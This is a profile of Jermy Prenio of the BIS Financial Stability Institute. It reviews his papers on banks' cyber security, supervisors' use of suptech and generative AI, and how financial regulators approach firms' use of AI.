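# Jermy Prenio: career and research at the BIS Financial Stability Institute

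## Who is Jermy Prenio, and what does he do at the Financial Stability Institute?

Jermy Prenio is a Principal Adviser at the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), a unit of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. Before joining the FSI in 2016, he worked as a regulator in the Philippines and then for an international association of banks. At the FSI he has written, mostly with colleagues, about how banks defend themselves against hackers, the software that supervisors use in their own work, and what regulators should expect of banks and insurers that use AI.

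### The BIS and the FSI

Central banks own the BIS, which acts as their bank, does economic research and gives them a place to meet. It also hosts several committees that write international standards for financial regulation. The best known is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for how much capital banks should have (roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything). The Committee has no legal power over any bank, so its standards take effect only when national authorities write them into their own rules. Many of those authorities have small staffs and no seat on the Committee.

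The FSI exists to help with that step. The BIS and the Basel Committee founded it in 1999, according to WatersTechnology's *Financial Stability Institute Names New Chair*. It offers supervisors training, meetings with their counterparts abroad, and papers that compare how different countries have handled the same problem. It does not write binding rules.

According to its *2025 in review*, the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) held 34 events that year, ranging from closed meetings for heads of authorities to webinars, and 2,937 people from 169 jurisdictions attended. Nearly 2,000 officials took one of its five online courses. The FSI also runs FSI Connect, a library of online tutorials that dates from 2004 and is open only to central banks, supervisors, deposit insurers and similar public bodies. In 2025, 288 authorities subscribed. The tutorials mostly cover international standards for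 banks and insurers, though one of the new sets that year dealt with AI and financial stability. The FSI also published 14 papers in 2025.

### From the Philippines to Washington to Basel

Few details of Prenio's career before the FSI are public. According to the BIS's profile, *Jermy Prenio*, he was a regulator in the Philippines, where he led the Task Force on Basel II Implementation.

Basel II was the Basel Committee's second capital standard. The first, from 1988, sorted loans into a few crude classes, so a bank needed as much capital against a loan to a shaky company as against one to a sound company. Basel II tied capital more closely to risk. In a June 2007 speech, *Basel II and risk management in the Philippines*, Amando Tetangco, then governor of the Philippine central bank, said banks would have to assess their risks properly and hold capital in line with them, and supervisors would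 judge the assessments. Banks would also have to disclose enough for markets to keep a check on them. He said the central bank's Monetary Board had approved the change in June 2006 and the move to the "standardised approach" would begin in July 2007 (Tetangco, 2007). Under that approach, a bank takes its risk weights from the regulator's rules rather than from its own models.

The Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Risk-Based Capital Adequacy Framework for the Philippine Banking System* applied the new rules to universal banks (large banks with wider powers, including investment banking) and commercial banks, along with their subsidiary banks and quasi-banks. In late 2007, only 38 of the country's 838 banks were universal or commercial banks. Those 38 held about 87% of all bank assets, according to figures that Espenilla (2008), a deputy governor of the central bank, presented at a conference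 in Tokyo.

Tetangco also said that the central bank's effectiveness as a supervisor mattered as much as the skills inside the banks. The same concern about whether the authority has people who can apply its rules recurs in Prenio's later papers.

The next post the BIS lists for Prenio is Deputy Director for Regulatory Affairs at the Institute of International Finance in Washington, an association of financial firms. There he led work to form the global banking industry's views on international regulation. The Institute is one of the main groups that respond on banks' behalf when a body like the Basel Committee asks for comments on a proposed standard. Prenio therefore came to the FSI having both put a Basel standard into effect and represented the firms subject to such standards.

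The only source for his education is the speaker biography in the programme of the World Bank's *Conference on Fintech* (2019), which lists an MA from the University of the Philippines School of Economics. Neither biography names his employer in the Philippines or gives dates for the posts he held before 2016.

### His title and duties

Prenio was a Senior Adviser when he spoke at the World Bank's conference in May 2019, and he had become a Principal Adviser by the time of the Cambridge SupTech Lab's *SupTech Week 2024* (2024). This is a senior specialist's post, a step or two below the Chair and Deputy Chair who run the institute. Other Principal Advisers include Jeffery Yong, who handles insurance and climate change and oversees the FSI Connect tutorials, according to the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) biography, *Jeffery Yong*. Senior Advisers, one rank below,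 include Renzo Corrias, who moved to the FSI from the Basel Committee's secretariat in 2025, according to the BIS's profile, *Renzo Corrias*.

His duties have shifted towards technology. According to the 2019 biography, he helped to manage outreach for banking supervisors and wrote for the FSI's main paper series, but it did not specify his subjects. The current BIS profile describes his published work as mainly about fintech (new technology in financial services), cyber security and "suptech" (technology that supervisory authorities use in their own work). He still helps to manage the outreach programme, which now serves financial supervisors generally. He also writes material for FSI Connect and coordinates the FSI's work on financial inclusion, which means getting useful financial services to people who lack them.

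Prenio manages the activities of the Informal Suptech Network, a group of authorities that tell one another what they have built and how well it works. In 2025 the network's members had three webinars and were invited to a BIS forum on AI, which included three sessions on its use in supervision. They also answered a survey that Prenio used as the basis for a paper on supervisors' use of generative AI. He was already a familiar figure in this field before he had his present title, and chaired the suptech session at the 2019 conference, with speakers from the Austrian and Dutch central banks and the Chinese regulator.

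### The papers and whose views they hold

The BIS listed 29 publications under Prenio's name in August 2026. Prenio has written for all three of the FSI's series: *FSI Briefs*, which are short technical notes; *FSI Insights on policy implementation*, which are longer studies of practical regulatory questions; and *Occasional Papers*, which cover a wider range of topics. In 2025, Prenio wrote or co-wrote four of the institute's 14 papers, including the survey of generative AI as sole author. The other three were on AI models that are hard to explain, training supervisors in technology, and financial health.

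These papers are not BIS policy. The *Insights* papers carry a notice that the views are solely the authors' and do not necessarily reflect those of the BIS or the Basel committees. The FSI's Chair authorises the publication of each paper, but no regulator has to follow the advice. The joint papers list the authors' names but don't show who drafted which part or insisted on which conclusion, so a reader can fairly attribute a finding only to all the authors together.

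### Banks' cyber security

Prenio's longest-running collaboration is with Juan Carlos Crisanto, now the FSI's Deputy Chair. Crisanto headed the regulation department of the Peruvian financial supervisor before joining the BIS in 2001, according to the IAIS's biography, *Juan Carlos Crisanto*. In 2016 he and Prenio wrote a paper with two others on the priorities of supervisors in jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee. The FSI had surveyed banking supervisors in 73 such jurisdictions, and most of those who replied named fintech and the cyber risk it brings as their top challenge.

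In August 2017, Crisanto and Prenio published a paper on that challenge, *Regulatory approaches to enhance banks' cyber-security frameworks* (2017). It was one of two papers that launched the FSI's *Insights* series, according to the BIS press release *FSI Insights on policy implementation series launched* (2017). Few countries then had rules written specifically for banks' cyber risk, and the paper compared four that did: Hong Kong, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Crisanto and Prenio read the published rules, interviewed officials and talked to people in the industry.

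Opponents of such rules argued that the threat changes so quickly that specific rules soon go out of date, and banks end up proving compliance when they should be defending themselves. Some in the industry added that banks already bear the cost of an attack and so have every incentive to prevent one. Crisanto and Prenio were not persuaded by this last point. It assumes that boards, once they see what good security costs, will always put it ahead of their other business aims, which they called "a rather strong assumption". Regulation at least makes boards consider the issue.

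They did share the worry about detailed rules. For example, requiring a bank to restore its systems within a fixed number of hours has a sensible purpose, but a bank rushing to meet the deadline may bring its systems back before checking that the intruder is gone. They advised treating cyber risk as part of a bank's general risk management and starting from existing technical standards, such as the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also wanted regulators to pay more attention to staff, since employees can click on suspicious links.

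The four jurisdictions' approaches to testing were converging. In the Bank of England's scheme, CBEST, for example, specialists first gather intelligence on who might attack a particular bank and how. Testers then stage such an attack on the bank's critical systems. The test assesses how well the bank detects the attack and responds. The bank then has to draw up a plan to fix what went wrong, and the regulator supervises that plan. Crisanto and Prenio doubted that most countries could copy this soon, because it needs experienced security professionals and good intelligence, which are both scarce.

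Six years later, Prenio and Crisanto returned to the subject with Jefferson Umebara Pelegrini of the Central Bank of Brazil. *Banks' cyber security* (Crisanto, Pelegrini and Prenio, 2023) covered the original four jurisdictions and eleven more, most of them emerging or developing economies. The additions included the Philippines and Peru, where Prenio and Crisanto, respectively, had been regulators.

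Their main finding was a "second generation" of rules. The first generation required banks to set up a process for managing cyber risk and to install standard controls, such as limits on who can get into which system. The second is based on the premise that somebody will get in anyway, so it focuses on whether the bank can keep working and recover. It therefore covers incident response, reporting and supplier management in more detail. Crisanto and Prenio had already described "assume breach" as the attitude of leading banks in 2017, and by 2023 regulators had built it into their rules.

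The change is clearest in how authorities treat suppliers. In 2017 most authorities held each bank responsible for the security of its suppliers, although US agencies could examine some of those firms directly. By 2023 the European Union had passed the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which puts critical technology suppliers under official oversight, and the United Kingdom was preparing something similar. The reasoning is that a handful of companies provide cloud computing to banks worldwide, and no single bank can manage the risk that one of them fails. Prenio and Fernando Restoy, then the FSI's Chair, had made this case in 2022. Crisanto and colleagues went further in the 2023 paper, suggesting that there might be room for an international oversight framework.

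Some other differences between the two papers are harder to interpret because the sample changed along with the rules. In 2017 regulators usually did not require banks to appoint a chief information security officer. The 2023 paper describes the requirement as increasingly common and names Brazil, Kenya, Mexico, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. Five of those six countries were not in the first study, so part of the apparent trend may come from looking at more countries.

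The emerging economies also tended to write more prescriptive rules. Crisanto and colleagues thought this was probably because expertise was scarce, and detailed rules help when few people in a bank know what good security looks like. They warned that such rules can lead to box-ticking. They also called writing the rules "the easy part", since international standards supply most of the content, while enforcing them takes skilled supervisors. They cited an International Monetary Fund survey of 51 emerging and developing economies in which 68% of authorities had no specialised risk unit in their supervision department, and 42% of the countries had no dedicated rules on cyber security or technology risk.

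Both papers compare what regulators require, but neither has data on whether banks under the second-generation rules suffer fewer break-ins or recover faster. The case for those rules therefore rests on the reasoning behind them and on how widely regulators have adopted them.

### Financial inclusion

As part of the work on inclusion, Prenio wrote *Financial health in review* with Sheirin Iravantchi and Friederike Rühmann. The Financial Stability Institute (FSI) and the World Bank jointly published it in October 2025. The paper reviews what seven financial authorities were doing to improve people's financial health, which is broader than having a bank account. The FSI describes financial health as a state in which people can manage their financial needs, cope with shocks, pursue their goals and feel confident about their financial lives.

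The paper is part of a wider FSI project on the subject that brings together the BIS, the standard-setting bodies and other international organisations. The FSI and the office of the UN's Special Advocate for Financial Health held a workshop in Basel in November 2025, and the FSI chose digital innovation as the theme of the next one.

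## What has he found about the technology that supervisors use?

Prenio wrote or co-wrote several studies of suptech between 2018 and 2026. The early ones covered what supervisory authorities were building. From 2024 he looked at whether supervisors relied on the technology, and found that many of the tools had not become part of their daily work.

### The first studies

Prenio wrote the first study, *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)* (2018), with Dirk Broeders, an economist at the Dutch central bank and Maastricht University. They examined what the earliest users of suptech had learned from using it to collect and analyse data from financial firms. These authorities' experience suggested that the tools could save money and make supervision more effective, though they also created operational risks and ran into problems with data, resources and the law. Because these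 authorities were pioneers, their results do not show what a typical authority should expect.

The word "suptech" dates only from 2017, and authorities used it loosely. *The SupTech Generations* (di Castri, Kulenkampff and colleagues, 2019) tried to define it more precisely. Prenio and his three co-authors divided supervisors' technology into generations and counted only the application of big data or AI as suptech. According to a co-author's post for the consultancy BFA Global, *The Emergence of 'SupTech'*, they surveyed 38 institutions, and about a tenth of the answers clearly described ordinary IT upgrades. Most of the technology that met their definition was still experimental.

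In 2021 Prenio, Kenton Beerman and Raihan Zamil studied tools for prudential supervision and how authorities used them during the pandemic. They thought AI was particularly useful for combining different kinds of evidence about a bank, such as regulatory returns, internal documents and news articles. They also said that authorities had to fit the tools into their existing procedures and set up proper governance for them, which became the subject of Prenio's next study.

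### Do supervisors rely on the tools?

In 2023, the FSI and the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, surveyed 50 authorities and found that 44 had put at least one suptech tool into service. In *Peering through the hype*, Prenio (2024) examined what happened to such tools afterwards. He surveyed 32 authorities in February and March 2024 and interviewed eight. Of the 32, 72% said they had deployed at least one tool successfully, but only 53% had one that was critical to supervision. Nearly all of them took "critical" to mean that supervisors could not carry out some process, or part of it, without the tool.

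The 53% figure is more informative. Every authority that assessed its deployments reported at least one success, but almost all of them judged success by how much staff used the tool. Only a small minority counted the problems the tool had found. Staff can use a tool widely and save time with it without catching failing banks any sooner.

The interviews help explain why only some tools became critical. One authority used a machine-learning tool to search the entire loan books of small banks and other lenders for loans in the wrong risk class. There were too many of these lenders for staff to do this properly by hand, so the unit that supervised them came to depend on the tool.

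A tool for analysing the minutes of banks' board meetings did much worse. Its developers had only two and a half years of minutes to train it on, from a limited number of institutions and in different formats, and the tool failed to pick up the main ideas. Supervisors also couldn't run it themselves, so they had to take the minutes to a data unit outside their department and wait for the results. In another case, supervisors were keen on a new store that brought all of an authority's data together, but only the few who knew a database language could retrieve data from it.

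Prenio advised authorities to start with the parts of the job that supervisors already find slow or difficult. Social media monitoring, by contrast, gave them an extra task they had not asked for. He also had doubts about international projects on topics such as crypto-assets or climate risk, because the tools may be of limited use if nobody has considered how national authorities supervise those topics.

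Authorities with a written suptech strategy were more likely to have critical tools. That could mean that strategies work, or that well-run authorities tend to have both. *Making suptech work*, a larger 2025 study that Prenio co-wrote with Gambacorta, Lauridsen and others, used the Cambridge SupTech Lab's survey data on 112 authorities in 97 countries. It followed adoption from proof of concept to prototype to full deployment, with a statistical model that treats starting to adopt suptech and adopting more of it as separate steps. Authorities with strategies for digital transformation, data governance and suptech tended to deploy substantially more applications. The sample is much larger than Prenio's 32, but the data still come from a survey rather than an experiment, so the same doubt about cause remains.

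### Generative AI

Prenio's next survey, reported in *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), was about generative AI. He collected answers from 42 authorities between January and March 2025. Thirty-two of them were experimenting with generative AI for supervision, developing applications or already using them. Only 12 were already using them, and only one had an application that supervisors needed to complete a process. At most of the others, use was optional.

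Most of the applications in use were for basic document work, such as drafting inspection reports or summarising news, often with public tools like ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Authorities were also developing chatbots to answer questions about their own regulations. These chatbots use "retrieval-augmented generation", in which the software searches the authority's documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Some of the chatbots cite the passages, so a supervisor can check the answer.

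More ambitious applications review the documents that firms submit. One authority was developing a tool to assess recovery plans, in which large banks set out how they would restore their finances in a crisis. The tool checks that the plan has the required elements, gives reasons for its findings and marks the parts that need a closer look. Supervisors make the final assessment. Another authority was building a new tool for board minutes, this time with a large language model. It would estimate how much each director dominated the discussion and how much the directors disagreed, and track changes between meetings. The immediate problem was keeping such sensitive documents secure.

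Some respondents expected generative AI to give them more accurate information. But the two main problems respondents reported in bringing it into supervision were inaccuracy and getting staff to accept it. Prenio's explanation was that authorities may worry less about errors while the tools only supply extra information that supervisors can disregard. That seems plausible, and it means these early uses are weak evidence of how generative AI would perform where supervisors had to depend on it.

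Prenio found no marked difference between advanced and emerging economies, but his respondents may be unusual. In *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, CGAP, a financial-inclusion group housed at the World Bank, cites a wider survey. In that survey, 18% of authorities in emerging and developing economies used generative AI in 2025, up from 8% in 2023. In Prenio's survey, which included advanced economies, the share was 29%.

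### Three systems and four generations

Prenio's August 2026 study, *High expectation but low integration* (Chiu and Prenio, 2026), is about the systems that all these tools must connect to. He wrote it with John Chiu of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks. They describe supervision as a cycle in which supervisors plan their work, assess a firm's risks, discuss their findings with the firm, agree on what it will fix, check that it does so and report the results.

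Three systems support this cycle. The data collection system stores what firms send in, records of contact with them, and outside information such as market data, and it supplies data to the other two systems. The workflow management system tracks supervisors' work, including inspections, findings, decisions and deadlines. The analytics system uses the data to assess risks and check whether firms comply with the rules.

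Chiu and Prenio then distinguish four generations, according to how well these systems work together.

| Generation | Contact with firms | Tracking of work | Data and analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Letters and phone calls | Paper files | Paper returns, which staff check by hand |
| Fragmented | Emails, with or without a central record | Excel files | Electronic returns, but staff update the data for analysis by hand |
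| Connected | A secure portal with central storage | Automatic | Systems for related tasks share data with analytical tools |
| Intelligent | One central record for each firm, or common data standards across systems | Uses the same information | Uses the same information |

An authority can use several generations of technology at once, for example if its data and analytics systems are connected but its supervisors still write to banks by ordinary email.

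The 2019 scheme covered only tools for collecting and analysing data. The new one adds workflow and correspondence, and puts much more weight on connections between systems. An authority with an excellent AI tool would have done well on the 2019 scale, but could still be in the second generation on the new one if staff had to load the data into the tool by hand. The definition of "intelligent" supervision does not require AI.

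To see what the connections are for, suppose an examiner visits a bank and finds that it has been lending against property without up-to-date valuations. In a fragmented system, the evidence stays on the examiner's laptop, and the manager sees only the final report. The bank promises new valuations by June, but the promise is in the examiner's inbox and the deadline is in a spreadsheet that somebody has to remember to open. A colleague at head office has found another weakness in the same bank's lending and saved it somewhere else. Whoever rates the bank's credit risk at the end of the year may see only one of these findings, and has no easy way to tell whether other banks have the same problem.

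In an integrated system, the examiner enters the finding in the bank's central record and attaches the evidence. The manager can question the reasoning before the report is final. The bank replies through a portal, which adds the reply to the same record, and the system alerts both sides as June approaches. The record also holds the colleague's finding, so the person who rates the bank sees both findings and can compare the bank with its peers.

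### The 2026 survey

Chiu and Prenio received survey responses from 43 authorities between February and April 2026. They also interviewed eight authorities at various stages of integration. Only eight of the 43 respondents had connected all their systems. Fifteen had connected some of them, usually by linking data collection to a related task, and 20 had no integrated systems.

Half of the authorities in emerging and developing economies had no integration, compared with less than a quarter in advanced economies. Six of the 43 authorities did not give their names, so they could not have been counted in either group. The figures imply that most or all of those six also had no integration.

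About two thirds of the authorities without integrated systems said their separate tools already met their needs, and none cited a lack of money. Chiu and Prenio think the main reason is size, since an authority with few firms to watch may not need anything more elaborate. This is a problem for their scale, which they offer as a path for authorities to follow, because a small authority with ten banks and well-kept spreadsheets might supervise them well while staying at the second generation.

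Authorities with integrated systems were more likely to use AI. Almost half of them used generative AI for supervision, compared with 20% of the rest. The gap was smaller for older kinds of AI, such as machine learning, which just over half of the authorities with integrated systems used, compared with 40% of the rest. Chiu and Prenio argue that integration makes AI easier to adopt because it provides consistent data in one place and lets staff test a new tool alongside their normal work.

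Chiu and Prenio's argument is most convincing for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal on their own. One unnamed authority has an agent that handles firms' applications for regulatory approval. It checks that an application has the required content and looks up data on the firm to see whether it meets the other requirements. It can then return the application, pass it to a supervisor or approve it. An agent needs access to all three systems to do this. Chiu and Prenio give no figures on how often this agent makes the wrong decision.

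Still, the survey does not show that integration causes authorities to use AI. The percentages for generative AI represent about 11 of 23 authorities against four of 20. If three of those 11 had answered differently, the gap would be about half as large. The groups also differ in other ways. About two thirds of the authorities with integrated systems had strategies for digital transformation, data governance and suptech, against 40% of the others. Authorities with capable staff and interested managers may be more likely to integrate their systems, write strategies and use AI, and some may have integrated their systems because they wanted to use AI.

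The respondents also belong to the Informal Suptech Network, whose activities Prenio manages. He acknowledged in 2024 that its members are the authorities most active in suptech, and suggested that this was why so many of them had a strategy when other researchers found that hardly any authorities did. Two of his co-authors on the 112-authority study wrote for the Florence School of Banking and Finance that only a small subset of authorities had moved from pilots to fully deployed systems. The share of the world's authorities with integrated systems is therefore probably lower than the 44 out of 50 in the 2026 survey.

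A separate survey points to wider use of AI. According to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), about three quarters of 35 institutions used AI for supervision, up from 24% the year before. Chiu and Prenio's percentages imply that about half of their respondents used older kinds of AI and about a third used generative AI. Definitions may explain some of the difference, since Central Banking counted any use of AI, most commonly summarising. Adoption also grew more slowly in Prenio's network, where the number of authorities using generative AI rose from 12 of 42 in early 2025 to roughly 15 of 43 a year later. Central Banking's figure tripled in a year, though with so few institutions, a change in who answered could explain part of the increase.

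### What gets in the way

Chiu and Prenio asked respondents to choose their three main obstacles to integration. Old IT, systems that could not exchange data and poor data quality each came up in more than 40% of the answers. Banks have had similar trouble meeting the Basel Committee's principles for collecting and reporting data on their own risks, so supervisors could learn from the firms they supervise. Interviewees added that a portal for firms gives hackers another way in, and that an attack can spread further in a connected system.

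In the interviews, though, authorities talked more about people and vendors. Good supervisors tend to be cautious and sceptical, which also makes them slow to accept new software, especially when they suspect that a vendor who knows little about supervision made the decisions. Vendors who know the subject are hard to find, and an authority can spend months explaining its procedures to consultants and still get a poor product.

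Vendors also tend to build their own models into their products. A small authority saves time by buying one, but may find it hard to switch later. A more advanced authority may have to give up models it has already built. Many authorities also appear to be choosing the same product, so one company's failure could disrupt supervision in several countries. Prenio had made much the same point about banks and their cloud providers. He and Chiu tell authorities to manage their suppliers as they expect banks to manage theirs. They suggest buying the technology and the expertise separately, and using open standards so that an authority can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. They also want authorities to develop software together, since authorities, unlike banks, do not compete with one another.

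The interviewees disagreed about when to bring in AI. Some that had integrated their systems years ago said they would now include AI from the start. Others wanted to get the basics right first.

The paper also describes four projects in detail. The Central Bank of Brazil has been building its own platform in stages since 2015. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which has limited resources, acted because support for its old system was about to end, and built a custom application on a purchased data platform. The European Central Bank says its platform supports over 70% of its supervisory processes. The HKMA adapted commercial software of the kind companies use to track customers, and organised it around a record for each bank. It reports that over 90% of the intended users work with the platform several times a week. Chiu works for the HKMA, so this is an insider's assessment, and the figures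 for the other projects also appear to come from the authorities that run them.

### What changed between 2018 and 2026

The biggest change in Prenio's work with his co-authors is what they count as progress. In 2018 and 2019, it was notable for an authority to have a suptech tool at all. By 2024 Prenio was asking whether supervisors could do without such tools, and by 2026 he and Chiu were warning that even good tools achieve little when the systems around them don't connect. They also write more about vendors and about staff who don't want to change how they work.

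The list of other obstacles has hardly changed. Broeders and Prenio named data as a problem in 2018, and it was still among the top three in 2026. Chiu and Prenio also repeat Broeders and Prenio's central claim that suptech could make supervision more effective. They add that authorities should judge integration by how effective supervision has become, but the surveys have mostly measured which tools authorities have and how much staff use them.

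## What do his papers say regulators should expect of firms that use AI?

Supervisors who are learning to use AI also have to judge how banks and insurers use it. Those firms have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what to charge for insurance and how much capital to hold, and supervisors already have rules for such models. Prenio and his co-authors wanted to know how far those rules cover AI and what regulators need to add.

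*Humans keeping AI in check* (Prenio and Yong, 2021), which the FSI released in August 2021, compares policy documents from financial authorities in the European Union, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also covers guidance that applies to every industry, such as the OECD's AI principles, and draws on interviews with the EU's banking and insurance authorities, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority.

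Most of the documents were discussion papers or statements of principle, so the comparison is much better evidence of what regulators in rich economies were thinking in 2021 than of what they enforced.

### Five principles

Because authorities used different words for similar ideas, Prenio and Yong sorted the documents' contents under headings of their own: reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics.

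Reliability means much the same for AI as for a traditional model (one that doesn't use AI or machine learning). The firm checks its data, decides how to measure accuracy, has the model validated and keeps it up to date. Supervisors usually have to approve significant changes to the internal models they have authorised, but some AI models adjust themselves as new data comes in. Prenio and Yong thought it made no sense to treat every small adjustment as a change, and would require re-approval only when the model's performance or outputs change significantly.

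Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result. An insurer looking for fraudulent claims can try to catch as many as possible or try to avoid accusing honest customers, but a model tuned for one will usually do worse at the other.

The board and senior management are accountable for the firm's models, as they are for everything else it does. Regulators also wanted firms to be accountable to customers. Under Singapore's principles, for example, a customer should be able to ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal against it and supply further information for the review. Similarly, Americans can already see their credit reports and have them corrected.

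To be transparent, authorities expected a firm to be able to explain how a model reached its result and to keep records that an auditor can follow. Supervisors already expected this of firms using traditional models, though some AI models are much harder to explain. More recently, authorities also expected firms to tell customers when AI has made a decision about them, what data it used and how the data affected the outcome. The Singapore authority warned that too much disclosure could confuse people or help them manipulate the model.

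In these documents, fairness mostly meant preventing bias that leads to discrimination. Ethics was broader and covered other ways of harming or exploiting customers, such as using illegally obtained information. It could also include whether a firm should use AI for a given task at all.

### Fairness is the main gap

Prenio and Yong mainly found that existing rules already covered most of this. The Basel Committee's core principles, for instance, require regular, independent validation and testing of banks' risk models, and the insurance standards have similar provisions. Other standards cover the board's responsibilities, documentation and codes of conduct. These rules apply to a model whether or not it uses AI.

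Fairness was the exception, at least for banks, because international banking standards are about keeping banks sound and don't directly address discrimination. International insurance standards do tell insurers to treat customers fairly. In some places, consumer law addresses discrimination. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics, and the EU and South Africa also have explicit protections. Elsewhere, consumer protection laws may not mention discrimination.

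A lender can discriminate without meaning to. A model trained on past lending records may give low scores to members of a group that received few loans, leading the lender to turn away people who would have repaid. A model can also infer changes in someone's life from their spending, even if the firm never collected data on those changes. Customers may not know that a bank refused them because of such an inference.

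Few of the documents defined fairness, which makes it hard to write a rule against unfair treatment. Prenio and Yong noted that researchers have more than 20 mathematical definitions, and that some unequal treatment is deliberate and widely accepted, such as lower premiums for careful drivers. Some authorities let each firm choose its own definition, much as it sets its own risk appetite. Prenio and Yong thought this appropriate, but warned that some firms would find it difficult and that the results might not meet customers' expectations. A more basic objection is that a lender could choose a definition that its model already meets.

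They suggested making non-discrimination an explicit aim of the law. This would give financial authorities a legal basis for guidance on AI, and hold decisions by people, traditional models and AI to the same standard. Using the same standard seems right, since it makes no difference to a rejected applicant whether the prejudice was in a loan officer or a training set. But such a law would not settle which definition of non-discrimination to use. A lender can approve the same share of applicants from two groups or apply the same cut-off for predicted risk to everyone, but it generally can't do both if the groups' predicted risks differ.

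### Humans as a safeguard

Authorities stressed human involvement more for AI than for older models. Some wanted a "human in the loop", who intervenes in each decision cycle, and others wanted a "human on the loop", who intervenes in the design and reviews the system later.

Regulators have treated human judgement differently for AI than for traditional models. When a bank uses its own credit ratings to calculate capital, the Basel rules require it to record each case where staff override the model and to track how those overrides perform. For AI, regulators tended to see human intervention as necessary to prevent unfair outcomes.

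Prenio and Yong raised several difficulties with having employees review a model's output. One came from the French supervisor, which had pointed out that a firm might hold an employee liable for overruling a model that turned out to be right. Employees who agree with the model also don't have to justify a different answer, so they have a reason to accept its output, and the review can become a formality.

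People who overrule an AI model may introduce their own biases, and a subjective override can be harder to explain than the model's original result. Prenio and Yong said it is somewhat ironic to ask humans to guard against unfairness that the AI learned from humans. Oversight also requires trained people, but one of the main reasons firms automate is to need fewer of them.

They concluded that human oversight involves a trade-off, not that regulators should give up on it. They gave no figures on how often reviewers catch real mistakes, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on that.

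It can also be unclear who is to blame when an AI model treats people unfairly. Prenio and Yong imagined a lending algorithm that systematically rejects black applicants living in one postcode. The developer may have had no say in how the bank used the model, the head of the credit department may not understand how it works, and the chief executive may never have looked at it. If the bank bought the model, the supplier could also be to blame, though most regulators hold the bank fully responsible for what it outsources.

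The board and senior management are ultimately responsible for a firm's use of AI, but staff below them can't tell from that what they are supposed to check. Prenio and Yong therefore argued that particular people within the firm must be clearly accountable.

### Four uses, four treatments

Requiring all of this for every piece of software would be wasteful, so Prenio and Yong proposed a proportionate approach, with stricter requirements for uses that could do more harm. They separated uses that face customers from those that don't, then divided each group by how serious the consequences could be. All four uses below would be subject to general rules on governance, risk management and data privacy, and to ordinary prudential supervision.

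| Use of AI | Additional requirements | Additional supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model for an internal process | None | None |
| Customer support chatbot | Fairness, ethics and data privacy | Ordinary work of conduct supervisors |
| Creditworthiness model | Stricter versions of all five principles and of data privacy, including duties to customers | Closer scrutiny by conduct supervisors, and reviews across the industry |
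| Model for regulatory capital | Stricter reliability, accountability and transparency, but no duties to customers | Supervisory approval, closer scrutiny by prudential supervisors, and reviews across the industry |

The internal model gets the lightest treatment because its mistakes mostly affect only the firm. A chatbot that answers basic questions can't do much damage either, but the public uses it, so the firm has to make sure it treats people fairly and protects their data. A creditworthiness model can prevent someone from borrowing, so applicants need an explanation and a way to appeal. An error in the capital model could leave a bank too weak to absorb its losses. That model doesn't make decisions about individual customers, so the bank has to satisfy its supervisor instead.

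The scheme is simple enough for a small authority to use, but some cases fit it badly. Prenio and Yong listed fraud detection as an internal use, and it would not normally need supervisory approval, so it would seem to get the lightest treatment. But a false alarm could lead an insurer to reject an honest claim. The creditworthiness model is also a prudential matter, because a bank that systematically misjudges borrowers ends up with bad loans. Prenio and Yong recognised this kind of overlap and wanted conduct and prudential authorities to coordinate more.

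### What the 2024 paper added

Three years later, Prenio and Yong returned to the subject with Juan Carlos Crisanto and Cris Benson Leuterio of the Philippine central bank. In *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), they reviewed newer guidance, particularly from Brazil, China, the EU, Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They examined how it applies to lending and insurance underwriting, the two financial uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

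By then firms were using AI for customer chatbots, for detecting fraud and money laundering, and increasingly for underwriting, where it helped them score borrowers, value collateral and extract information about insurance risks from unstructured material. They were more cautious with generative AI, and mostly tried it on internal work to make staff more productive. Crisanto and colleagues attributed this caution to several worries, including customers' reactions, dependence on outside suppliers and uncertainty about regulation.

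Most financial authorities still had no separate rules on AI. In an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, most respondents planned no new ones for finance. Crisanto and colleagues thought this was probably because existing regulation already covered the main themes, as Prenio and Yong had said in 2021. Financial regulators also generally try to write rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses.

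Crisanto and colleagues nevertheless named areas where authorities might need to clarify their rules or write new ones, especially for firms' core business:

- who is responsible at each stage of an AI system's life, and when a human should step in
- what expertise a firm needs before it expands its use of AI
- how to manage the risks of models that are hard to explain
- whether existing rules on data are strong enough
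- who is accountable when several companies combine to provide one service, as when a bank supplies accounts through another firm's app
- whether authorities should directly oversee the few large technology companies that supply cloud computing and AI

The last of these extends Prenio and Restoy's 2022 argument about cloud providers to AI. Most authorities still left firms to manage their suppliers themselves.

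Crisanto and colleagues also wanted countries to agree on what AI is. Some definitions are so broad that they may include basic statistical models that banks have used for years. A regulator that writes a special rule for AI using such a definition could cover most of the models it already regulates.

### Has the international guidance arrived?

In 2021 Prenio and Yong saw room for standard-setting bodies to develop international guidance or standards on AI in finance. Everyone already accepted the existing high-level principles, and the authorities they covered saw little need for more, while firms were asking what to do in practice. They suggested that regulators could compile the best practices emerging in the industry. Full standards might follow as authorities shared more experience, and could serve as a minimum benchmark for countries just starting out.

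A few global bodies had clarified how their existing rules applied to AI by the end of 2024, and the IAIS published a paper for insurance supervisors in 2025. The broadest guidance came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which is separate from the FSI. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies to watch for threats to the financial system.

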